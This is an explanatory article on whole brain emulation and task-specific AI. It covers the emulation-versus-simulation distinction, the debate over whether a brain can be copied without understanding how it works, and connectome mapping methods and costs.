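# Whole brain emulation and task-specific AI: which comes first, and what each means for safety

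## Two routes to machine intelligence

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to make a thinking machine by scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on a computer. The idea, informally called uploading, has appeared in science fiction for decades, but nobody has done it with a human brain. To make task-specific AI, or narrow AI, engineers build or train a system to do a particular job, such as driving a car, without using any brain as a template.

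### The parts of a brain

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body and two kinds of extension: dendrites, which receive signals, and an axon, which carries signals away. NINDS, the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, likens dendrites to the branches of a tree and the axon to a long tail. The axon's signal is a spike, or action potential, which EBSCO's *Neurons (biological psychology)* describes as a rapid shift in electrical polarity that travels along the axon. The axon ends at a synapse, a tiny gap between one neuron and the next. There the spike triggers the release of neurotransmitters, chemicals that cross the gap and make the next neuron more or less likely to spike.

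The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a single neuron can form thousands or tens of thousands of synapses, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026). All behaviour depends on which neurons connect to which, how strong the connections are, which chemicals pass across them, what electrical properties each cell has, and how all of this changes over time. Brains learn and remember through plasticity, the lasting changes in which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear.

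A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists can already map every synapse of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* puts a similar map of the human brain far beyond present technical and economic reach. Even a perfect connectome would show only the brain's wiring. To simulate a working brain, a modeller also needs the update rules, which state how each neuron and synapse changes from moment to moment and over hours or days.

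### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. An emulator for an old games console is a program that reproduces the console's processor and memory so that its games run on a new machine. It does not reproduce the electric currents in the chips, because only the stored bits and the operations on them matter to the game. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the idea to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They use "simulation" for mimicking a system's outward results and "emulation" for mimicking the internal causal process that produces them.

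They also give a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that turns one state into the next and g is the rule that turns a state into an output. The model has a state X(t) and rules F and G of its own. Start the model close to the original's state and feed both the same inputs. If the outputs agree within some tolerance, the model is a simulation. It is an emulation only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This shuts out a model whose inner states evolve in the wrong way and whose output rule G happens to convert them into the right answers.

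Brains cannot strictly pass this test because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the copy and the original grows until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own background noise. An emulated person would not repeat the original's every word, but would say things the original might have said.

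Whether a model counts as an emulation also depends on the level of detail. A model that reproduces every neuron's spikes but only approximates the chemistry inside each cell is an emulation at the level of spikes but a simulation at the level of molecules. It is an open empirical question which level is detailed enough to preserve thought.

The reason to think a computer could do any of this is the physical Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can compute whatever a physical process computes. If brain activity is a computation in this sense, software can reproduce it in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the calculation may still not be feasible in practice.

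*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text, so it can write in the diarist's style and produce the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory from the copied synapses, or report that there is none. The model can't do this because the diary contains too little information to identify the brain that wrote it; a great many different brains could have written the same text.

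Figures from Sandberg and Bostrom show how wide the gap is between even a detailed record of a life and the brain itself. A lifelong recording of a person's experiences and actions would take up fewer than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, spread over some 10²² possible connections between neurons. If the wiring were random, just specifying which connections exist would take around 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, some fourteen times what the recording holds. Real wiring is far from random, and a modeller could fill in much of it from what all human brains have in common, but not the features that set one person apart.

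A current project shows how easily the two ideas can be confused. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford University plans a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model that will learn from about 14,000 hours of brain imaging. Researchers hope to collect the data from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours a person. One of their main instruments is functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen and blood flow but, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, cannot resolve individual neurons or single spikes. Even if the model predicts the scans well, the data will not ensure that its inner workings match those of the cells, so at the level of neurons it will be a simulation. The University of Warwick uses "digital twin" more narrowly, for a model of one specific person's brain that keeps taking in new measurements.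 A model could meet that definition and still be a simulation in the 2008 sense.

### Brain, mind and person

Sandberg and Bostrom define three terms, each a special case of the one before. A brain emulation models the states and workings of a brain in fairly fine detail. A mind emulation is a brain emulation accurate enough to produce the effects of a mind, including any inner experience. A person emulation is a mind emulation of one particular mind.

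The order matters because success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A model might produce the slow electrical waves of deep sleep found in any human brain without having anything we would call a mind. Another might learn and behave like a typical human without reproducing any particular person. A person emulation has to reproduce one individual's memories and character, which are stored in fine details of synapses that differ from one brain to the next.

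The meaning of "person emulation" varies, even within the roadmap. In its table of success criteria, the term has a looser meaning, a copy that can fill a social role, for example by doing every task in a normal human job. That sense suits economic questions about what work the copy can do, but the stricter sense is better for questions of trust, which depend on whose memories and character the copy has.

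"Whole brain" is also a loose term. With no agreed standard, Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original. They assess accuracy separately, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be inaccurate.

### From nothing copied to one brain copied in full

Four more terms cover the rest of the field.

- Task-specific AI does a limited set of jobs; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives self-driving cars as its example of a narrow system.
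- General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most or all of the mental work that a human can do.
- De novo AI is AI, narrow or general, that people design and train without copying a brain.
- Neuromorphic AI borrows working principles from the brain without copying any individual brain.

Many AI systems fall between task-specific AI and AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, including today's chatbots and coding agents. Such a system can still fall short of a human in some respects. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

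These systems can be sorted by breadth or, as on the line below, by how much of a brain their makers copy. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) orders de novo AI, neuromorphic AI and emulation by their similarity to the human brain, and places a generic human brain between neuromorphic AI and emulation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, describes several projects that fall between these points.

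| Kind of system | What its makers take from a brain |
|---|---|
| De novo AI | Nothing beyond the loose idea of a neural network |
| De novo AI fine-tuned on brain data | Recordings that adjust an otherwise ordinary system |
| Neuromorphic AI | Working principles |
| Models trained on brain activity and behaviour | The patterns of activity, but not necessarily the mechanism behind them |
| Emulation of a generic human brain | The detailed mechanism, with no particular person's memories |
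| Person emulation | One brain in full |

The approaches at either end of the line are easier to place than those in the middle. It is hard to say whether a system built on the brain's principles is closer to a brain than one that reproduces recordings of its activity. Neuromorphic AI is the hardest to place because definitions of it differ. Eth uses the term for AI that is loosely based on how the brain works and copies a few of its key features. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI*, an entry on a forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, gives a stronger definition, in which most of the functionality comes from the human brain and the makers need to understand it only well enough to run it. By that definition, neuromorphic AI belongs right next to the emulation of a generic brain.

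Even systems at the "nothing copied" end draw on brains in some way. Artificial neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, began as simplified mathematical models of biological ones. Language models also learn from enormous quantities of human writing, like the diary model but with millions of diarists, although their makers don't copy the mechanism of any brain.

Comparing emulation with task-specific AI covers only two of the possible kinds of machine intelligence. An emulated human would have general intelligence from the start, because the original person did. AI built from scratch can be narrow or general, and much of the safety debate is about whether it should stay narrow.

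### Why compare them

Sandberg and Bostrom took emulation seriously in 2008 because the problem, though formidable, appeared to have a well-defined goal that engineers could perhaps reach by extending existing technology. They wrote that artificial intelligence, by contrast, had no "clear metric of how far we are from success".

Emulation did seem to offer such a metric. Their roadmap sets out a ladder of achievements:

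1. an inventory of the brain's parts, and a complete three-dimensional scan;
2. a database that combines the two;
3. a model that shows basic brain-like activity, such as a sleeping or waking state;
4. a model that behaves and learns like a typical member of the species;
5. a model that resembles one individual more than any other. (With an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise it.)

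The higher rungs are filling a human social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom list these but mostly set them aside as too poorly understood to test. For the lower rungs, a forecaster could estimate the scanning and computing that each level of detail requires, extend the trends in both, and find the earliest date when the resources would be available.

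Half of this contrast has since reversed, because AI now has yardsticks, though people dispute them. Hendrycks and colleagues score a system from 0 to 100% on ten equally weighted abilities, drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence and the tests psychologists base on it. They gave GPT-4 (2023) 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Newer models have replaced both, so these scores illustrate how the scale works rather than the current state of AI. Whether speed deserves the same weight as reasoning is debatable, but people can now compute a score and argue about it, which was not possible in 2008.

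The goal of emulation is as clear as ever, but the remaining distance has proved harder to measure than the approach's early advantage suggested. Although there are now standard benchmarks for predicting neural activity, Zanichelli and colleagues find that the field as a whole lacks standardised criteria for judging an emulation, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful one must include.

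The two routes raise the questions of which will reach human-level ability first and which is safer, and the answers affect each other. Sandberg and Bostrom already listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation, and whichever arrives first will change the conditions under which people develop the other. Progress on one can also help the other, since neuroscience that serves emulation also serves neuromorphic AI. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that a brain can be copied part by part without anyone understanding how the whole thinks, the first emulated mind could be running before its makers can explain it.

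## Understanding the parts of a brain without understanding the whole

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that engineers could build a brain emulation with little more than component-level understanding, which means knowing what the neurons and synapses are, how they connect and how they respond. Whole-system understanding, or knowing what the brain's circuits compute and how this produces intelligence, could come later or not at all. If they are right, emulation is mainly a matter of measurement and computing power. Otherwise, the builders of the first emulation will already know a good deal about how intelligence works, and other people could use that knowledge to make AI without copying a brain.

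### What the hypothesis assumes

The starting assumption is that two things suffice to reproduce a brain's behaviour: a database of low-level facts about its parts, and local update rules. A rule is local if a part's next state depends only on its present state and on the signals that reach it. In the notation of the emulation test, the brain's state x(t) splits into the states of its parts, and the one large rule f splits into many small ones. For part number i,

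xᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(xᵢ(t), sᵢ(t)),

where sᵢ(t) stands for the signals arriving from other parts and from outside. The modeller needs the small rules and the wiring, which determines what goes into each sᵢ. Nobody needs a description of f as a whole. A computer applies the small rules again and again, and the behaviour of the whole follows from them whether or not anyone predicted it.

Sandberg and Bostrom give brain rhythms as an example. Suppose the brain ties the features of a concept together by making groups of neurons fire in step. If this rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their networks, a model that gets those properties right would reproduce it, even if the modeller had never heard of the theory.

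They also hold that knowing the layout and responses of a piece of cortex is logically separate from knowing what the layout is for. Scientists could in principle learn every detail of the brain's parts and their interactions and still have no idea how these produce intelligence or consciousness.

Whole brain emulation also assumes that scientists can understand the brain's parts well enough to simulate them accurately, and that engineers can build a computer that can run the simulation.

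Sandberg and Bostrom write, "Brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding." They argue that modellers need theories to judge which data are relevant, and some knowledge of higher-level phenomena to test their models against. They expect the builders to end up with a broad grasp of low-level processes but to remain far from a full account of thought. Most of the later dispute is about how much functional understanding is needed.

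### How much detail is enough

A modeller has to choose a level of detail somewhere between whole brain regions and single atoms. Emulation is feasible only if the details below some such level make no difference to what happens above it, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Lasers have it, because a physicist can calculate how the main patterns of light grow and fade without tracking individual atoms. Computers have it too, which is why a console emulator can ignore the currents in the chips. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies keep altering large ones, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without also simulating the small-scale flow.

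It is an open question whether the brain is more like the laser or the fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht (2008) in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. A cut-off might still exist at the synapse, where a simple model of how signals and synaptic strengths change could replace the detailed chemistry. Another might lie between single molecules and their concentrations. If there is no cut-off, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

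At the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, John Fiala proposed eleven levels of detail at which a modeller could stop. From level 4 down, each level includes everything in the level above and adds more.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as working units, wired in the pattern common to the species |
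| 3. Analog network populations | Neurons or groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
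| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough and would require scanning the brain at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9, although mature ones could run mostly at 4 or 5. Fiala considered level 4 the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, but thought level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, proteins and chance events at synapses contribute to the brain's computation.

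A show of hands at one workshop is weak evidence, but nobody has since replaced it with a firm answer.

The choice of level also determines how much theory the modeller needs. At the level of molecules, the basic mechanics are well understood and the data are simple, mostly types and positions, but the computing demands may be impossible to meet. Level 1 needs comparatively little computing, but the modeller has to know what each area of the brain computes, which is the knowledge that emulation was supposed to do without. So the hypothesis is most plausible at the levels where emulation needs the most computing. Levels 4 to 6 are a compromise, but the modeller there already has to master the complex physics of cell membranes.

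### The case for copying without understanding

The games-console emulator is the clearest model for the hypothesis. Its programmer has to know what the console's processor does with every instruction, but can run games on the emulator without knowing how they work. The comparison is limited because engineers designed the processor to follow a fixed list of instructions, and there is no such list for neurons. The list tells the programmer from the start which level of detail to copy and what each part should do.

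The economist Robin Hanson, in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, argues that people can make up for not understanding the whole brain by studying its cells. Designers of an ordinary human-level AI have to find a substitute for nearly everything useful that a brain does, while designers of an emulation only have to find a substitute for what a cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. Most of a cell's complexity serves other purposes, such as reproducing and defending itself, and a model can leave that out. Simple cell models would also allow less detailed scans and smaller computers. Hanson therefore thinks the comparison between the two routes depends mostly on whether an adequate model of a cell is simpler than an adequate model of a brain.

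Hanson allows that the best substitute for a brain could be simpler than the best substitute for a cell, even though a brain itself cannot be simpler than its cells. That would count against emulation. It could happen if intelligence were essentially simple but evolution had built it out of very complex cells and had not simplified them, despite strong selection for designs that use fewer resources. He doubts this because human brains look complex, while the functions cells perform for the brain seem simple in the parts that people have managed to emulate, such as those that first process sight and sound.

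In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives another reason to expect scale separation. Evolution shaped the brain to process signals robustly, so the physical quantities that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else in the cell. He argues that artificial ears and eyes work because natural ones isolate their signals in this way.

As part of his case, Hanson argues that a system that can do the wide range of things brains do probably has to be complex, even if each task is simple. But that range also counts against his argument about cells. The cells in the eye and ear, where signals enter, have a narrow job. Brains also time the release of hormones, keep a daily clock and connect a bout of nausea with a meal eaten hours earlier. The cells behind these functions may need quite different models, and we can infer little about them from the simplicity of the first stages of vision.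 Hanson's comparison with AI is also out of date. When he wrote, successful artificial systems could do only a small range of human tasks, whereas today's general-purpose systems can do a wide variety.

### Details that only a theory would reveal

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes Hanson's passage on signals to state the view he rejects. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, would like Hanson to be right, because an opaque copy of a kind and clever person, which people could run but not alter, would be safer than a copy they understood well enough to modify. But he expects that nobody will get a working emulation without first reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out what its circuits do and how.

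One of his examples is the release of milk during suckling. Every few minutes, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a brain region that controls many hormones, fire together and send a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. The researchers who studied these neurons knew exactly what they wanted to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to reach, but explaining the pulses still took some twenty years because neither synapses nor electrical junctions connect the cells. In their 2008 computer model, the cells coordinate through chemicals that seep out of their dendrites, which in the standard picture only receive signals. An emulation of these neurons based only on a wiring diagram would therefore have left out this mechanism.

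A neuron's behaviour may also depend on input from hours earlier. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something will come to avoid the taste, but not if the sickness follows within minutes or only after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found a probable mechanism in a part of the cortex called the insula. A new taste starts two molecular processes there within 15 to 30 minutes, and one winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. Plasticity is hard to measure even when researchers know what to look for. An experimenter who assumed that only the last few seconds of input mattered could collect data from these cells that made no sense, and have no sign that the cause was hours earlier.

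Byrnes uses such cases to question the assumption that modellers would have far fewer different low-level components to characterise than different functional circuits to understand. If a few kinds of neuron made up a great variety of circuits, the assumption would hold, and copying a brain without understanding it would look like the easier job. Byrnes suspects that the two numbers are about the same. Many neurons have metabotropic receptors, which respond to a chemical signal by setting off a chain of reactions inside the cell. These reactions can change the cell's learning rules, the activity of its genes or the chemicals it produces, over almost any length of time. A modeller would have to trace them for every type of neuron that has them.

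The odd details may not matter for thought. Byrnes admits that nobody would care if an emulation lacked taste aversion, but he worries about similar processes that might matter more. For example, people seem to recall an idea more easily if they last thought about it three hours ago rather than yesterday, and an emulated scientist might need that ability. Experimenters might catch such effects without a theory by recording every type of cell for days under many conditions, but they would have no way of telling when they had recorded enough.

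Evolved systems may also lack the clean separation between scales that designed systems have. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), Byrnes describes how Adrian Thompson (1996) used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a chip with rewirable logic gates. The circuit performed its task with only 37 gates, which seemed too few. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, used some transistors as something other than on-off switches, and appears to have relied on stray electrical coupling between its parts. A copy that reproduced only the logic gates would have left out part of what made the circuit work.

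Brains may depend less on physical quirks than Thompson's circuit did, because each animal grows a new brain and an evolved design cannot rely on the quirks of a single piece of hardware. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, the neuroscientist Randal Koene said that features such as bursts of spikes and groups of neurons that duplicate one another's work make the brain's signals more reliable. Koene, who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, accepts scale separation with reservations. He expects modellers to work mostly at one level and to model particular parts in finer detail.

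### Repairing a copy that does not work

Suppose a team scans a brain, builds the model and starts it, and nothing resembling thought appears. The fault could lie in the scan, in the software that turned the scan into numbers, or in a process that nobody knew to include. Byrnes writes that until the simulation reproduces the right behaviour, the team has "a bad model and no clue how to fix it". If the team had reverse-engineered the brain first, it would know what each part of its code was supposed to do and could test whether the part did it.

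The stomatogastric ganglion, a circuit of some thirty neurons that produces a rhythm in crabs and lobsters, illustrates the problem. Sandberg and Bostrom count the lobster's version among the few neural networks whose models are not much simpler than the originals. *The Idea of the Brain*, a book that Byrnes quotes without having checked its references, reports that decades of mapping, recording and modelling have not fully revealed how the circuit's functions emerge. Both statements can be true, since a detailed model can exist without a full explanation, as the hypothesis predicts. But these researchers could compare each attempt with a rhythm they already knew, whereas a team that didn't know what a circuit was for would have nothing to compare its model with.

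Koene's view has changed over the years. In 2014 he agreed that builders need to understand only the parts and their interactions. He also complained that the 2008 roadmap had concentrated on how to scan the brain's structure and neglected system identification, the engineering problem of working out what an unknown component does from its input and output signals.

By 2021, Koene was calling the older idea "a bit naïve" in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth*. He said it presumes that researchers have collected the right data, converted them correctly into the numbers the model uses, and chosen the right model. Researchers have to test all of this, and they can't test a model of the human hippocampus, a region important for memory, without knowing fairly well how a real one works. Koene still holds that they don't have to understand everything about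 a particular person. They need a thorough, testable understanding of human brains in general, to which they can then add one individual's data.

Byrnes agrees with Koene that understanding will come first, but for a different reason. Koene thinks builders need to understand the brain to check their work, which leaves open how deep that understanding has to be. Byrnes thinks emulating a brain is much harder than learning its algorithms well enough to build a general AI, so people will finish the easier job first. He therefore expects people to know the main secrets of human intelligence before anyone can emulate a person.

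In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene treat the level of detail as a trade-off between a model's performance and the resources needed to collect its data and run it. As the title indicates, they think functional tests should guide the choice. This is a sensible way to decide what to leave out, but it means the project again needs some functional understanding, because somebody has to know which functions to test.

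A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 essay describes a plan that would need very little understanding of either the parts of a brain or the whole. Researchers would film and record real mice in great detail and train a neural network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like a real one. They would then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. This might work, but the result would be a simulation, like Stanford's planned digital twin.

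### A chip that scientists could copy but not explain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that people already understood completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I computer used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and worked out the connections among its 3,510 main transistors. A simulator based on that map and the known behaviour of a transistor could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

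Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and the three games as its behaviours. In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time, by jamming each one on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped exactly one game. Each transistor helps to carry out a small general operation, such as adding two binary digits, and has no special connection with any game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

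Other standard methods were just as misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A technique that condensed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording learned little from this about how the chip processes information. None of the methods showed them that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends the numbers to a unit that does the arithmetic, as engineering students learn.

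The simulated chip is good evidence that a wiring map and a rule for the components can reproduce complicated behaviour, and that a perfect copy does not automatically explain that behaviour. But the chip was an easy case. It has one physical type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Transistors also behave predictably, by a rule engineers already knew, and anyone could check the copy by looking at the screen. Jonas and Kording urge caution in generalising from processors to brains. They add that better theories would have been the most obvious help. For example, if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them.

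The copy was also too slow for playing the games, running about 1,000 clock cycles a second compared with more than a million in the original. Byrnes argues that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 game Pong in real time if it had to simulate a chip's individual transistors, so practical progress depends on understanding the logic of the algorithm. Ordinary emulators support this, since they run old games easily by reproducing the processor's instructions without simulating its transistors.

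The analogy is imperfect. Jonas and Kording note that brains work far more slowly than even this old chip, which leaves a computer more time for each step, but that far more happens in parallel in a brain. Even a copy too slow to be useful, needing a year to think for one second, would still show that copying without understanding is possible.

### What survives

The hypothesis is sound as a claim about logical possibility. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that a simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly be enough, even if quantum effects turned out to matter for the mind. Building one would require physics and an impossibly detailed scan, but no theory of thought. Byrnes's examples are consistent with this, but they suggest that the list of things to copy at any practical level of detail is longer and stranger than it looks.

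The claim that there is "little need" for whole-system understanding is too strong in practice. In the work on oxytocin, researchers depended on a known function to find the mechanism, and Koene came to think that emulation would depend on functional knowledge in the same way. Builders may still need much less than a theory of intelligence. To recognise a bad copy of a hippocampus, they have to know what a hippocampus does, but they could know that without being able to explain how a person has a new idea. Nobody has measured the gap between the knowledge builders need and a theory of intelligence, and the fully mapped roundworm is an obvious place to start.

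The order of discoveries is the most uncertain part. Byrnes expects the algorithms to come first because a circuit's function can be simple even when its mechanism is very complicated. Researchers have studied the lobster's thirty-neuron circuit for decades, but it only produces a rhythm, which he says a programmer could write in one line of code. He also argues that M cannot exceed the low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which have to specify the whole body as well as the brain's design. But the same genes also have to specify every low-level component, so the gene count does not show which list is shorter. Byrnes calls his confidence that people already half-understand the cortex a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries.

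If they are right about the brain, researchers could copy it before they understand its algorithms. Mapping of the brain's structure is advancing quickly. In December 2025, Carboncopies, a foundation that Koene started, called the progress extraordinary and cited complete connectomes for the fruit fly and the zebrafish. It said the main challenge now is turning a finished map into a working model, which it calls the functionalization problem.

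## What has to be measured

The functionalization problem exists because an emulation needs both the brain's wiring and its update rules, and a finished map contains only the wiring. Researchers read the wiring from dead tissue, but most of the evidence for the update rules has to come from living cells. Mapping the wiring of a human brain is mainly a matter of scale and money, but some of the update rules can't be measured with any existing instrument.

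### From tissue to wiring diagram

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a map has to show synapses 200 to 800 nanometres wide, the gaps of 20 to 30 nanometres inside them, and axons as thin as about 50 nanometres. Researchers therefore want images whose voxels (three-dimensional pixels) measure 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer together than about 250 nanometres, so for decades researchers had to use electron microscopes.

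1. Researchers pump preserving chemicals through the brain as the animal dies, so that the tissue keeps its structure, and then take the brain out.
2. They stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes stand out, and cut it into slabs and then into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick.
3. An electron microscope photographs every section. In a variant, the microscope photographs the face of a block, a diamond knife or an ion beam removes a thin layer, and the microscope photographs the new face.
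4. Software aligns the images into one solid volume. Bad alignment is a leading cause of mistakes later on.
5. More software traces the cells. A flood-filling network, for example, starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object.
6. People proofread the result. They look for splits, where the software has broken one neuron into pieces, and merges, where it has joined two neurons into one.

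The last step is the slowest because neurons are so long and the sections so thin. A one-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth. Software that lost track of the axon once in every 10,000 images would make about five mistakes along it, and a single mistake can attach everything beyond that point to the wrong cell. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, a co-author of the brain emulation report, puts the proofreading time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches.

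*Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating proofreading, calls it intractable to ensure that an entire large reconstruction is correct. Teams instead aim for a chosen level of completeness, judged by how much of the connectivity lies in well-reconstructed pieces. The best-known mouse dataset, MICrONS, covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, in which Princeton University (2025) counts more than half a billion connections. Software found those connections, but by the count in Zanichelli and colleagues, people had fully proofread only about 1,700 of the roughly 100,000 neurons. In a similar block of human cortex, which is less than a millionth of a brain, they had proofread 104 of about 16,000.

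### Enlarging the tissue and labelling the cells

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. Researchers soak a slice in the ingredients of a hydrogel, the absorbent material in nappies, and anchor the tissue to the gel. When they add water, the gel swells evenly and stretches the tissue with it. After a sixteenfold expansion in each direction, two points that were 16 nanometres apart are about 250 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. The drawback is that the volume grows about 4,100-fold, so a human brain of 1.2 litres would become about 4,900 litres of gel.

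LICONN, a light-microscopy method from 2025, produces images good enough to trace every neuron in a small block of tissue. A team at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria developed it with Google, and it resolves about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Its images can also include colour, while electron micrographs are grey and show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry. Google Research's *A new light on neural connections* explains that a light microscope can detect fluorescent markers for many different molecules and line them up with the wiring. The molecules marked with LICONN included proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and a protein found in gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopy tends to miss.

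Colour can also help with proofreading. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, adds genes that make each neuron produce its own random mixture of marker proteins that serves as a barcode. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a version with 18 proteins. Each is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. If the software loses an axon at a torn section, it can look for the same barcode on the other side.

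A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so with 18 proteins, about 270 neurons would share each barcode on average. Two neurons with the same barcode cause confusion only if they come near each other. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million of the human brain's neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, which compares well with the error rates of electron microscopy. Getting the genes into the cells is a bigger obstacle. Viruses usually carry them, and one of the better candidates for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. The proteins also spread unevenly, so the far end of an axon may show a slightly different barcode from its cell body. Living cells have to make the proteins, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need the gene treatment before death.

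### What a map costs

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or roughly $5 million for the whole animal. Recent projects on small animals such as larval zebrafish and fruit flies cost about $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for a billion dollars would require a cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. The price has fallen 165-fold in four decades, and for a human brain it would have to fall another 10,000-fold. The drop needed is even larger than that, because the $100 figure is for small neurons, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

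In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. Schons reports that imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 microscopes about five years, proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Payne adds $400 million a year for two years of alignment and tracing by computer. On these figures, human proofreading makes up 86–95% of the total cost, so replacing the proofreaders would change the estimate far more than improving the microscopes would.

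PATHFINDER, which Google and its collaborators announced in 2025, is designed to reduce the human proofreading needed. It cuts the volume into fragments that are almost certainly correct and generates many possible ways of joining them into neurons. A second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, then scores how realistic each proposed neuron's shape is, including its branches and curves. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, this let a proofreader check up to 84 times as much tissue per hour, or about 67,200 cubic micrometres.

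At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres, would take 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, the wage Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreading, the work would cost about $74 million. Without the 84-fold gain it would cost about $6 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range. A human brain is 2,400 times as large, so it would take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion at the same rate. PATHFINDER may therefore have brought proofreading a mouse brain within the budget of a large science project, provided it works as well across the whole brain as on its test images. For a human brain, proofreading would have to become almost entirely automatic.

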